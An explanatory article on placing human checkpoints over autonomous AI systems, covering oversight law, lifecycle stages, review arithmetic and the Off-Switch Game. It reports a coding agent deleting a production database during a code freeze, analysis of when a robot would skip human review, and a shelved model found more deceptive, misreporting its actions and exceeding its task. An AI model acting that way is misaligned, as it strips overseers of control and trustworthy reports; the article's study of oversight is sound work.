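# Where humans must keep control of autonomous AI systems, from design to self-replication

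## What a human guarantee is and which decisions it covers

A human guarantee is the requirement that people supervise an AI system at chosen critical points before and during its use. The phrase translates the French *garantie humaine*, which comes from medical ethics and health law, but the idea can apply to any autonomous system, meaning one that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person deciding each step. Autonomy comes in degrees. An AI agent that writes code, spends money and sends messages for days has far more autonomy than software that sorts X-rays into normal and suspicious.

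People decide to build an autonomous AI system, developers test it, a company or public body releases it, and people use it, change it and eventually retire it. Law or company policy can put a checkpoint at any of these stages, where the system or its developer may not proceed until a named person has decided. The main difficulty is deciding where the checkpoints should go and what the person at each one must be able to do.

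### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers usually describe the person's position as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system prepares a decision and waits for a person to approve it. For example, software drafts a report on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist must sign the report before it is sent. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In the same example, the software sends reports as it writes them, and the radiologist follows on a screen and can hold one back. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene before the result takes effect.

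These phrases describe little more than where a person is placed in the process. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that a person who only approves a result the computer has already settled adds just "a veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. They accept that a human in the loop can work, but they want whoever builds the system to argue specifically that it does. They attribute part of the problem to the picture of a single loop with people inside or outside it. That picture comes from a military model of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and it draws attention to the deciding and acting, although most of the known failures are failures of orientation. For example, a radiologist who no longer reads films unaided may still sign every report, taking part in the decision without fully understanding the case.

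A weakness of being on the loop is that people may stop paying attention. John Havens, who ran an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the engineers' association IEEE, told Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, that the most dangerous arrangement is one where people hear that the system works 99% of the time and that they need only sit there. When something goes wrong, he said, they struggle to refocus.

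### Control and oversight

Regulations often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood distinguish them by timing and level. Control is operational and happens before or during the system's action, to prevent a failure. They define it as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", an older definition from research on company boards. Oversight either happens afterwards or is part of management and policy. Its purpose is to find and repair failures and give people reasons to avoid the next one.

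Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory where an automated line makes a product and an inspector at the end throws out the faulty units. If the manager counts only the line as the system, the inspection is oversight, because the inspector stands outside the system and corrects its output after the fact. If the manager counts the line and the inspector together, the same inspection is control, because it is part of how the system prevents faulty units from reaching a shop. Manheim and Homewood let management choose the boundary, provided it writes down which method of supervision it is using and for what purpose.

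Inspection counts as control only if the product is held until the inspection is done. If the kettles ship on Monday and the inspector samples them on Friday, she has no control over Monday's kettles, however the boundary is drawn. Similarly, an alarm that tells an operator an AI agent is misbehaving does not provide control if the operator has no means of stopping the agent. According to Manheim and Homewood, oversight that aims at prevention always depends on some control.

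Control does not always need a person. Fuel-injector pumps work too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set limits beforehand and the machine enforces them. This works because the engineers know the pump and can list the conditions it will meet. Manheim and Homewood argue that nobody can design adequate limits in advance when the context shifts or the range of possible actions is open, at least until research on provable safety guarantees produces usable results. This is a strong claim, but if it is even roughly right, general-purpose agents will need human judgement, which is slow, at some points while they run.

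### Critical points, and how the idea reached the law

The French principle is a response to that slowness. David Gruson, a specialist in health law, founded Ethik-IA, a group of academics that launched the human guarantee in 2017. *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé* (Allouche, 2021) traces the idea to a thriller Gruson was writing about an AI that makes vaccines in an epidemic. He could not make the plot credible without somebody supervising the machine, and friends who read the draft saw a legal principle in it. The worry behind the principle was what Gruson called delegation. When software recommends one treatment with 99% confidence, based on 500,000 earlier cases, both doctor and patient may stop asking questions.

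Gruson's central idea is that humans should supervise AI at critical points, not at every step. He told a parliamentary committee in September 2019 that putting people at every step would block the technology, so the critical points had to be identified case by case (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 30*, 2019). His group had worked with a genomics team at the Necker hospital in Paris to draft a prototype guide that marked the sensitive points in using AI on genetic data. He also warned that heavy French regulation would drive doctors and patients to tools built abroad under weaker rules. Gruson had by then joined a data company, which is relevant to this warning, although the argument does not depend on who makes it.

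The principle entered official language with CCNE's *Avis 129* (2018), the opinion in which France's national ethics committee prepared the revision of the country's bioethics law. Gruson had co-written the working-group report behind it. The committee's definition, which Allouche quotes, combines human supervision of any use of digital technology in health with a right for anyone who wants it, at any time, to reach a human being who can explain their care. "Any use" sounds wider than "critical points", but the two are compatible if every use falls under supervision and the supervisors act only at selected moments. The committee's next opinion, in 2019, fits this reading because it named specific checks: the quality of the data, the fit between the algorithm and the question, and a test of the result on independent data.

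Parliament was less sure how to handle the human guarantee, and Allouche traces the article through four drafts. In February 2020 the Senate wrote that no medical decision may rest solely on an algorithm. The Assemblée removed that sentence in July. In February 2021 the Senate restored it and, for the first time, wrote the words "principle of human guarantee" into the bill. The Assemblée then replaced both with wording from its rapporteur, Berta (2021), in *Amendement n° 1042*, and something close to that became Article 17 of the law of 2 August 2021.

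According to Gruson's *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé*, the article requires a health professional who uses a device trained on massive data to make sure that the patient knows about it. The professionals concerned must also know, and must have access to the patient's data and the results. Designers must make sure that how the system works can be explained to users. The text of the law does not contain the words "human guarantee". Gruson finds them in the explanatory statement that accompanied the bill, although the sentence he quotes from it refers to guaranteeing "a human intervention". Berta's amendment required that the patient be informed beforehand, but the enacted sentence omits "beforehand".

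A lawyer in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin* reads Article 17 as ensuring that people keep control of the machine. That reading seems generous, because Article 17 gives doctors and patients the information they need for control but does not require a system to stop and wait for anyone. Gruson himself concedes that the legislature was less precise about supervision than about informing patients.

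The principle stayed closer to its original form abroad. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, reissued as ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), calls it "human warranty" and recommends points of human supervision upstream and downstream of the algorithm, with professionals, patients and designers choosing the critical points together. Gruson attended that expert group as an observer. He also counts Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, as the same principle. His advocacy did much to spread the idea, and the number of institutions that have adopted it is not evidence that it works.

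### Who pays when it fails

The most common criticism is that the principle leaves liability unsettled. At the 2019 hearing, Serge Uzan, vice-president of the French medical council but speaking for himself, complained that the bill would make doctors explain algorithms they had never learned to understand and then hold them responsible for the outcome. He told the Assemblée nationale that he did not object to responsibility, but that the bill did not provide the means to bear it.

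Allouche heard much the same in interviews with designers of AI tools and health professionals. Liability came up in five of the seven interviews, mostly as the doctor's. One interviewee pointed out that when the software reports a tumour, the doctor can look for it and can fairly be held responsible for that check, but when the software misses a tumour, she has nothing to check. A rule that "the doctor decides" treats the two cases alike. Allouche concludes that the principle is necessary but insufficient. Seven interviews for a master's thesis cannot show what the profession thinks, and she finished before the law passed. But none of the duties in Article 17 settles who compensates an injured patient either.

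Allouche reports Gruson's reply that the ordinary law on defective products and on damage caused by things is enough for now. The WHO guidance offers human warranty as a way of assuring responsibility, but acknowledges, in ITU's edition, that dividing responsibility between manufacturers and clinical users "remains unsettled in the laws of most countries". It suggests holding everyone involved in developing and deploying the system jointly responsible, regardless of fault. This would at least remove the temptation to put a person at a checkpoint mainly to have someone to blame.

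### The Asilomar principles and the decisions at stake

The French texts mostly assume that someone has already chosen to use the machine. An earlier set of principles addresses that choice. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, gathered more than a hundred researchers and others at Asilomar in California, where they drew up 23 principles for AI. The principles are not binding, but well over a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed them. Under the principle headed "Human Control", people "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in the service of objectives that people have chosen.

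The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that he could not see what breaking this rule would look like, since people build every AI system and so have in some sense delegated whatever it decides. He made sense of the rule by reading it as requiring people to delegate deliberately. The person controlling a walking robot doesn't choose where each foot lands, for example, but someone has decided to be comfortable with the robot choosing. Greene worried more about flexible systems. An employee told to solve a problem doesn't need to be told not to murder anyone or spend all the company's money on it. A machine may lack those background assumptions, and then, Greene asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objected that it is partly too late to choose, because people are too slow to supervise automated trading or a power grid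 in any meaningful way.

Another Asilomar principle calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly raise their quality or number. It does not forbid such systems, whereas some later proposals treat copying without human approval as a red line.

So a human guarantee has to cover several kinds of decision besides releasing a product. Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision and letting it act without a person deciding each step. Tuning means adjusting a system's output, either by changing a single result or by changing the settings that produce results. Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own instructions, memory, code or weights (the numbers it learned in training), or to its successor. Self-replication means that a system makes a working copy of itself that can run without the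 original. In the last two cases, the system that needs approval may also be the one making the change, which weakens a checkpoint that relies on the system to stop and ask.

### The parts of a checkpoint

To turn "a human must approve" into a checkpoint, whoever writes the rule has to specify six things. For example, a hospital might want its software to clear normal chest X-rays without a radiologist reading them.

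| Part | What the rule must fix | In the X-ray case |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A named person, with a named deputy | The head of radiology, rather than "the department" |
| What question | Something specific to which "no" is a possible answer | May this version clear films of adult outpatients for six months? |
| On what evidence | What the person must see before answering | Findings the software missed on the hospital's own films |
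| With what power | To refuse, to narrow the permission, to withdraw it later | She can exclude a group of patients or switch the function off |
| If nobody answers | The state in which things stay | Radiologists go on reading every film |
| What is recorded | The decision, its reasons, the evidence and the date | A signed note that names the software version |

Uzan's complaint applies most to the evidence. If the head of radiology sees only the films that the software flagged, she learns nothing about the tumours it missed, which are the risk of letting it clear films alone. The hospital has to have radiologists reread a sample of the films it marked normal before she can judge that risk.

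A power to refuse may exist only on paper. If refusing means that the hospital misses its waiting-time target and she must explain why, while approving takes one click, she has the veneer that Manheim and Homewood describe. Timing also matters. The hospital review panels that Gruson favours provide useful oversight, but they review past cases, so they cannot replace a decision that the software has to wait for.

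People who draft these rules tend to forget to say what happens when no one replies. If the request counts as approved after 48 hours without a reply, the hospital has moved its radiologist from in the loop to on the loop, whatever the policy document says. Treating silence as refusal is usually safer, but a machine that is keeping a patient breathing should not stop because a message went unread. The rule for such a machine has to name a safe state in advance, and someone has to check that the machine can stay in that state until a person arrives.

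The record cannot settle who is liable when something goes wrong, but a court or an insurer can use it to learn who made the decision, what information that person had, and whether they were free to refuse.

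## Choosing the points at which a human must decide

A checkpoint is useful only while the person at it can still change the outcome. A hospital that has bought X-ray software can refuse to use it, but cannot choose the images the developer trained it on. Whoever places checkpoints therefore needs to know which stages a system passes through and what a person can still change at each one.

### What stays open at each stage

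A research group at IEEE's Standards Association divided the life of a military AI system into nine stages, which IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* offers as a way to determine human responsibility throughout that life. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the AutoPractices Project at the University of Southern Denmark, lists practices for each stage, drawing on surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 specialists. The toolkit does not list what becomes fixed when each stage ends, but its practices imply most of it.

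| Stage | What a person can still change | What is hard to change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before development | Whether to build the system, what it is for, how much risk is acceptable | The purpose, because developers collect data and write code to fit it |
| 2. Research and development | The training data, the operator's screen, the system's ability to stop and wait | The design, unless the developer pays to redo the work |
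| 3. Procurement | Which product to buy, and on what terms | The supplier and its priorities |
| 4. Testing and evaluation | The permitted uses, the repairs, whether to release at all | Faults that the tests missed |
| 5. Training and integration | Who operates the system, what they know, how many systems each person watches | The operators' skill and workload on the day |
| 6. Political and strategic decisions | Whether to use the system in this conflict or for this purpose | The commitment to use it, which commanders must work within |
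| 7. Command of an operation | The place, the hours and the limits for this operation | The limits, if the system goes out of contact |
| 8. Use | A single action, which an operator can hold, override or abort | The effect of that action |
| 9. Review, reuse or retirement | Whether the system continues, and with what changes | The evidence, if nobody kept the logs |

The order is loose. Training and political judgement go on throughout, and an update can send a system back to testing.

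Most of these stages exist outside the military too. A hospital that buys finished X-ray software starts at procurement. If the developer trained the software mainly on films from one region, the toolkit advises against assuming that it works elsewhere, but by then the hospital can only test for the problem or buy something else. A radiologist reading the result on a busy morning can overrule the software on one film, but she cannot give herself more time or make the screen show a second possible diagnosis, because other people settled those things when they drew up the rota and designed the screen.

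The toolkit's main lesson is that early choices limit later ones, so commanders and senior leaders "may think they have more agency than they actually do". Testing may not be able to fix a risk that early decisions left unaddressed. The lesson draws on what the specialists told the project, though not all of them necessarily agree with it. The project did not measure whether any of its practices changes what operators decide.

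An essay from the Hoover Institution goes further, claiming that people have most control over an autonomous weapon during political decisions and early research, and least at the time of use. That seems right about the system in general, but less so about any particular act. Early checkpoints can rule out whole classes of action, but the official who approves a weapon's purpose cannot know who will be standing near the target six years later. Only a late checkpoint can take account of such facts. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, similarly feared that its own government's position might place human control disproportionately in early research and development.

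### The touchpoints in the UN weapons talks

Governments had worked through much of this in April 2018, when a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) met in Geneva. The chair showed the delegations a slide, nicknamed the "sunrise" slide, of the "touchpoints" between people and machine. In the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), human control can enter in four phases:

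- research and development
- testing, evaluation and legal review
- deployment, with command and control
- use, including the power to abort

Some delegations wanted to add national policy and the decision to buy to the start of the UN list, and an assessment of use to the end. With those additions, the list covers nearly the same stages as the IEEE one. The main difference is that IEEE gives procurement and training their own stages. This helps anyone placing checkpoints, because a purchasing officer and a head of training are different people and each can let a problem through.

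The delegations also discussed what a person must be able to do while the system is in use. The operator must understand the situation and be able to intervene, either at every step of targeting or at least when the system selects and engages a target. Only people may redefine the mission. The delegations did not agree on how much control is enough, and the chair's list of candidate adjectives included "substantive", "meaningful", "appropriate" and "sufficient". The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) described the key issue as ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. A carefully limited mission might achieve this without anyone approving each shot.

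Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) think it is a mistake to seek a single rule for all weapons and all uses, because such a rule generally turns out too permissive or too restrictive. They consider the Dutch approach too permissive because it treats commanders' planning of an attack as sufficient control. According to Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), their later work replaces the single rule with if-then rules, which state what the human must do given what the mission is, where it happens and how the system performs it. The human's role may be to confine the system to a fixed area and set of tasks ("boxed autonomy"), watch it throughout and step in when necessary ("supervised autonomy"), or control every critical event directly ("denied autonomy").

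Rules in this form also suit a hospital. If the patient is an adult outpatient and the software finds nothing abnormal on the X-ray, the software may clear it. If the patient is a child, a radiologist reads the X-ray first.

### When a step needs a person

Whoever writes the "if" part has to know which facts should require a human decision. Five matter most: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, how much time there is to intervene, whether a person can tell a right output from a wrong one, and whether someone must be accountable for the result.

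A human check can prevent the most harm when an action's effects would be severe and hard to reverse. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. A pause before the deletion would have caused little delay. An agent like this may also make hundreds of edits that a programmer can reverse in a minute, and pausing before each of those would be a nuisance.

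A system can pause for a human decision only if there is enough time. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, list "time to decide" among six dimensions of human control that a NATO team developed. The others are freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. They also note that live supervision fails when an enemy jams the link, an incoming rocket leaves too little time, or there are more machines than people to watch them. The checkpoint then has to move earlier rather than be dropped, with people setting limits in advance on the system's area, hours and behaviour. Boardman and McNeish's model requirement is that a new system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand and act, and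 each project replaces the bracketed words with a measurable figure.

People often overlook verification. Even when a reference in a scientific paper has its authors, title, journal and year in order, a checker who reads only the paper can't tell whether the cited work exists. Li and colleagues show more generally that if two runs of a system leave identical records but only one kept to its goal, no monitor that reads only the record can classify both correctly. Adding a second monitor that reads the same record doesn't help.

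The result also applies to human reviewers. Someone who approves an agent's work based only on the agent's own summary cannot detect anything the summary leaves out. The check requires outside information, but that information need not come from a person. For example, a library search will show whether the cited paper exists. A human check may be unnecessary when a lookup can verify the output, and it mostly adds delay when the reviewer has no outside information.

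Accountability can require a person even when that person makes the output no more accurate. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Someone at the airline had to be responsible for the fare rules and for what the chatbot said about them.

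### Sorting tasks into tiers

Li and colleagues combine considerations like these into four grades, each high, medium or low. The grades cover how verifiable the output is, how long or irreversible the chain of actions is, how disputed the goal is, and how heavy the accountability is. Typical combinations of grades form five tiers.

| Tier | Typical tasks | Where people decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Proof checking, reconciling payments | Before the run, when they review the specification and the checking program |
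| 2. Statistically auditable | Recommendations, sorting content | In periodic audits of samples |
| 3. Long-chain, open-ended | Long-running agents, automated driving | At spaced checkpoints and before irreversible actions, with automatic safeguards where events outrun people |
| 4. Goal-generating | Research agendas, policy goals | When they set or revise the goal, with the AI as adviser |
| 5. Accountability-terminal | Medical sign-off, court decisions | At a final signature, where rules require an answerable person |

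One task can belong to several tiers, as the paper's example of a coding agent shows. A compiler checks whether the code compiles, which is Tier 1. Tests sample the program's wider behaviour, which is Tier 2. A long series of edits and retries is Tier 3, an unresolved question about what the program should do is Tier 4, and a release that needs a formal signature is Tier 5. This usefully breaks down the vague question of whether to "supervise the agent". A human would also have to check a deletion like Replit's before it happened, since Tier 3 requires a check before serious irreversible actions.

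The grading is less convincing. Li and colleagues' scale gives long chains of actions and irreversible actions the same grade, so they grade the agent's chain "high" although the agent works in a sandbox, a closed test environment where mistakes do no outside harm. A team that looked only at the grade would supervise a long series of harmless retries as closely as a database deletion. The team would do better to grade length and irreversibility separately.

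Human review can also be the wrong safeguard for the coding agent. Suppose the agent has to update one service, which it reaches through an alias, a name that the network translates into a particular machine. If somebody has pointed the alias at a different service, the log entries may look the same as they would for the right one, and an engineer reading them would approve the update. Checking an authenticated identity for the target would catch the error without the engineer's review.

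The hospital's X-ray software is harder to classify. Radiologists can reread a sample of the films it cleared, so the task looks like Tier 2. Each film involves a short chain of actions, but a missed tumour may be impossible to put right. Medical sign-off is also a standard example of Tier 5, which would require a radiologist to sign off every film. The choice of tier therefore determines whether the software may clear normal films alone. Tier 5 applies "where governing rules require an answerable person", so the answer depends on the law. If the law doesn't settle this, the hospital has to weigh the benefit of having a radiologist read every film against the cost.

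The paper's title overstates its argument. Li and colleagues conclude that human judgement is an "ineliminable structural requirement", but they consider only AI systems that serve human purposes, and they define a system's goal as the standard that an authorised person or institution has set. That people must authorise the goal follows almost from these definitions. How often anyone must check a running system is a separate question, and there they expect automation to keep growing.

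### Spacing checkpoints in a long task

For long tasks, Li and colleagues offer a formula. Divide the task into units, such as one cycle of editing, testing and retrying. Let p be the least probability that a unit is correct, given that the earlier ones were. A stretch of L units is then entirely correct with probability at least p to the power L. The designer chooses a target τ for each stretch, and the longest acceptable stretch is

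L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down.

If p is 0.95 and the designer accepts a 0.5 chance of success, checkpoints can be 13 units apart. Raising the target to 0.9 cuts the gap to 2 units. People can check less often as systems improve, because raising p to 0.99 with the target still at 0.5 widens the gap to 68 units.

The formula leaves out the reviewer's errors, which depend on a separate quantity, q, the probability that a checkpoint catches and corrects a mistake. For a task of 100 units with 8 checkpoints, Li and colleagues set q at 0.99, which is optimistic, and find that the chance of any checkpoint failing is at most 3.8%. With q at 0.9, the bound rises to about 33%. Both figures are upper limits, not forecasts, and the paper makes clear that the numbers are illustrative. Anyone who uses the formula has to measure p and q in their own deployment first.

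The most practical reason to check an agent during its run, instead of certifying it beforehand, is that it will meet conditions nobody tested. Li and colleagues give a theoretical reason by proving that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will keep to its goal for ever. Their proof relies on an unlimited future, so it has little bearing on an agent that runs for an afternoon.

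### What a review is worth

This example combines severity and reviewer error. Suppose an AI system proposes an action that gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 20 with probability 0.2. If it acts without review, the average gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

Now suppose a person can approve or refuse the action, and a refusal has a value of 0. A perfect reviewer would approve all the good actions and none of the bad ones, for a total value of 8. A real reviewer errs with some probability e, which we assume for now is the same for good and bad actions. She approves a good action with probability 1 − e, which contributes 8(1 − e), and a bad one with probability e, which subtracts 4e. The total is 8 − 12e.

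Review is better than no review when 8 − 12e is greater than 4, so the reviewer's error rate, e, must be below one third. If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the action is worth 6.8. If she is wrong 40% of the time, it is worth 3.2, which is less than the 4 it would be worth without review.

Review also takes time and money. If each review costs c, it is worthwhile only when c is less than 4 − 12e. With an error rate of 10%, the hospital or company should spend at most 2.8 on a review. If a review costs 1, the reviewer must err less than a quarter of the time for the review to be worthwhile.

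Suppose the system improves until 99% of its actions are good. Review then helps only if the reviewer errs less than about 2% of the time, because she has so many good actions that she could refuse by mistake. A human check that made sense for an earlier system may therefore do harm with a more reliable one, unless the stakes have also risen.

Suppose instead that the system is the same but a bad action loses 200. Acting without review is now worth −32, so nobody should allow it. With review, the action is worth 8 − 48e, which is positive only if the reviewer errs less than one time in six. If she errs more often, the best policy is not to let the system act at all. When the possible loss is large enough, the action therefore needs a ban rather than the fallible human check that people tend to add when stakes are high.

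The assumption of equal error rates matters a good deal. Let f be the rate at which the reviewer refuses good actions and m the rate at which she approves bad ones. With the original numbers, a reviewed action is worth 8(1 − f) − 4m. A reviewer who approves everything has f = 0 and m = 1, which gives 4, the same as no review, and the review still takes up her time. A reviewer who never refuses a good action and catches half the bad ones raises the value to 6. Judging a checkpoint therefore requires both error rates. Li and colleagues similarly ask evaluators to record both the mistakes that checking repairs and the correct answers that it spoils.

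### The same comparison from the machine's side

*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when a machine has an incentive to let a human stop it. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to serve the person's interests, but it is uncertain whether the action would do so. Li and colleagues summarise the result as showing that deferring is the better choice if the robot is uncertain and the human judges correctly.

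The arithmetic of review gives the same answer. For a robot facing the gamble above, the expected value is 4 if it acts, 0 if it switches itself off and 8 if it waits for a perfect judge, so it waits without being forced. This result is attractive because the robot's willingness to be stopped follows from its own aims.

The result weakens if the human can err. If the probability of error is e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e to the robot, and the robot does better by acting at once if it believes e is above one third.

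Confidence also weakens the robot's reason to wait for a human decision. If the robot is certain that the action is good, it expects 10 from acting and 10(1 − e) from waiting, where e is the human's error rate. It therefore prefers to act if the human ever errs, and is indifferent otherwise. An overconfident robot can skip a review that would have helped. Suppose its actions are good 80% of the time but it believes the figure is 99%, and the human errs one time in ten. The robot expects 9.7 from acting and about 8.9 from waiting, so it acts, although acting is actually worth 4 and waiting is worth 6.8.

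The game also assumes that the robot shares the person's aims and is unsure only about what those aims require. A machine with a different aim would make the same calculation with different payoffs, so the result gives no reassurance about that machine. These assumptions don't make the game wrong, but they make it a poor basis for letting a system decide when to ask. If a step needs a human decision, something other than the system's judgement should hold the action until the human decides.

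### Too late and too many

People who place checkpoints tend to make one of two mistakes. The first is to schedule the human's decision too late to change anything important. If a committee meets to approve a system after the contract is signed, the staff are in training and the minister has announced the opening date, it can still refuse in theory, but refusing would cause a scandal. The remedy is to require the decision at the last point when refusal would still cause little disruption. For the X-ray software, this means testing it on the hospital's own films before the hospital signs the contract. A later check can still be useful if it is for a narrower decision, such as whether a particular film needs a second reading.

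The opposite mistake is to ask for so many decisions that none gets proper attention. Gruson argued for critical points on the grounds that a human at every step would block the technology. Often, though, people keep it moving by approving without looking. The AutoPractices toolkit warns repeatedly of cognitive overload and decision fatigue, particularly when one person works with several systems at once.

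Suppose an agent sends a supervisor 240 requests in an eight-hour day, each with the original odds and payoffs. She has two minutes for each and errs 40% of the time, so the day's actions are worth 240 × 3.2 = 768. Without a supervisor, they would have been worth 960. If she sees only 20 requests, she has 24 minutes for each and errs 10% of the time. Those 20 are worth 6.8 each, and the other 220, which go ahead without review, are worth 4 each, for a total of 1,016. The gain should be larger if somebody can pick out the 20 riskiest requests for her.

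These error rates are invented, and a real organisation would have to measure its own. But the calculation shows why adding a checkpoint is not always the cautious choice. Each new checkpoint takes the supervisor's attention away from the existing ones, so whoever proposes it should say which existing request the supervisor can stop reading, or who will pay for a second supervisor.

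## Approving a system before release and at each later version

The hospital's X-ray software needs approval at several stages. Its developer approves the design, an outside assessor usually examines the product, the hospital decides whether to use it, and somebody has to decide again when a new version arrives. In the European Union, the AI Act governs most of these decisions. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices and AI that helps decide who gets a job or a school place.

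### What the developer must build in

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it runs. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things overseers must be able to do. The Act doesn't specify a method, so the right-hand column shows only one possible approach.

| What the overseer must be able to do | A way to provide it in the X-ray software |
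|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Miss rates for each type of finding, and a warning when films come from an unfamiliar machine |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | Training with films that the software got wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note on what a score of 0.9 means, since it may not mean a 90% chance of disease |
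| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that puts a cleared film back on the radiologist's list |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A switch after which radiologists read every film |

A developer may build these measures into the product or, where appropriate, specify them for the buyer to carry out. Software that clears films without anyone looking at them, but lets a radiologist call them back, could satisfy the list. An assessor could demand more, because oversight must be proportionate to the risks, but Article 14 generally requires only a human on the loop.

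The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The system's user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their errors are independent, together they let through one in a hundred. The true figure will be higher, because both will probably look at the same blurred picture and tend to make the same errors. Although a false match in policing, migration, border control or asylum can deprive someone of their liberty, EU or national legislators can waive the rule for those uses if they consider it disproportionate.

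### What the Act leaves to the hospital

The Act calls the hospital a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the deployer must tell the developer and the authorities, and suspend use. This duty to suspend is the strongest part of the Article because it gives the hospital a reason to switch off the software even if the developer disagrees.

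Article 26 sets no minimum time per film and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff, so a hospital could appoint a well-trained overseer without giving her time to do the job. Deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A tumour that the software missed in January may not cause symptoms until the following year, so a hospital that deletes its logs after six months will not have them when it needs them as evidence.

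None of these duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety law. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same months. X-ray software, as a medical device, would normally fall under the later date.

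The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when its high-risk duties take effect, until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by a final deadline. The exemption spares developers from redoing old work, but also gives them a reason to leave old products unchanged.

### Who approves the first version

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, AI in regulated products goes through the product's existing assessment procedure. For much medical software, this means inspection by a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Developers of most stand-alone systems, including those that rank job applicants, carry out the assessment themselves.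 Developers of biometric systems can do the same or use a notified body if they have applied recognised standards in full; otherwise, they must use a notified body. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, and the Commission has not yet put the new wording online, so some details may differ.

Before that, the developer also judges whether its system is high-risk. A system in a listed field can fall outside this category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. A commentator quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said that this "significantly raises the stakes for providers", since other duties depend on this classification.

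It is also not always clear when a release happens. Developers often put unfinished models on public comparison sites, switch some users to a new version without announcing it, or give selected customers a private preview. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that the Act exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions". High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, whereas general-purpose models seem to have none. If regulators count every preview as a release, developers face the full set of duties for each experiment, but if they count none, a model can reach many people before anyone has to approve it.

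### How frontier developers decide

Developers do not need an outside body's approval to release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. They follow rules they wrote themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three of these policies in an early edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found the same basic sequence in each. The company tests the model for dangerous capabilities during training, before release and afterwards. If its safeguards are not enough to manage the risks, it halts development or release.

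Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A model that crosses a threshold can therefore still be released. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI began releasing it in September 2026 in a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

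Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor. But the change makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

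On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes a statement that the model had fallen short on safety. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

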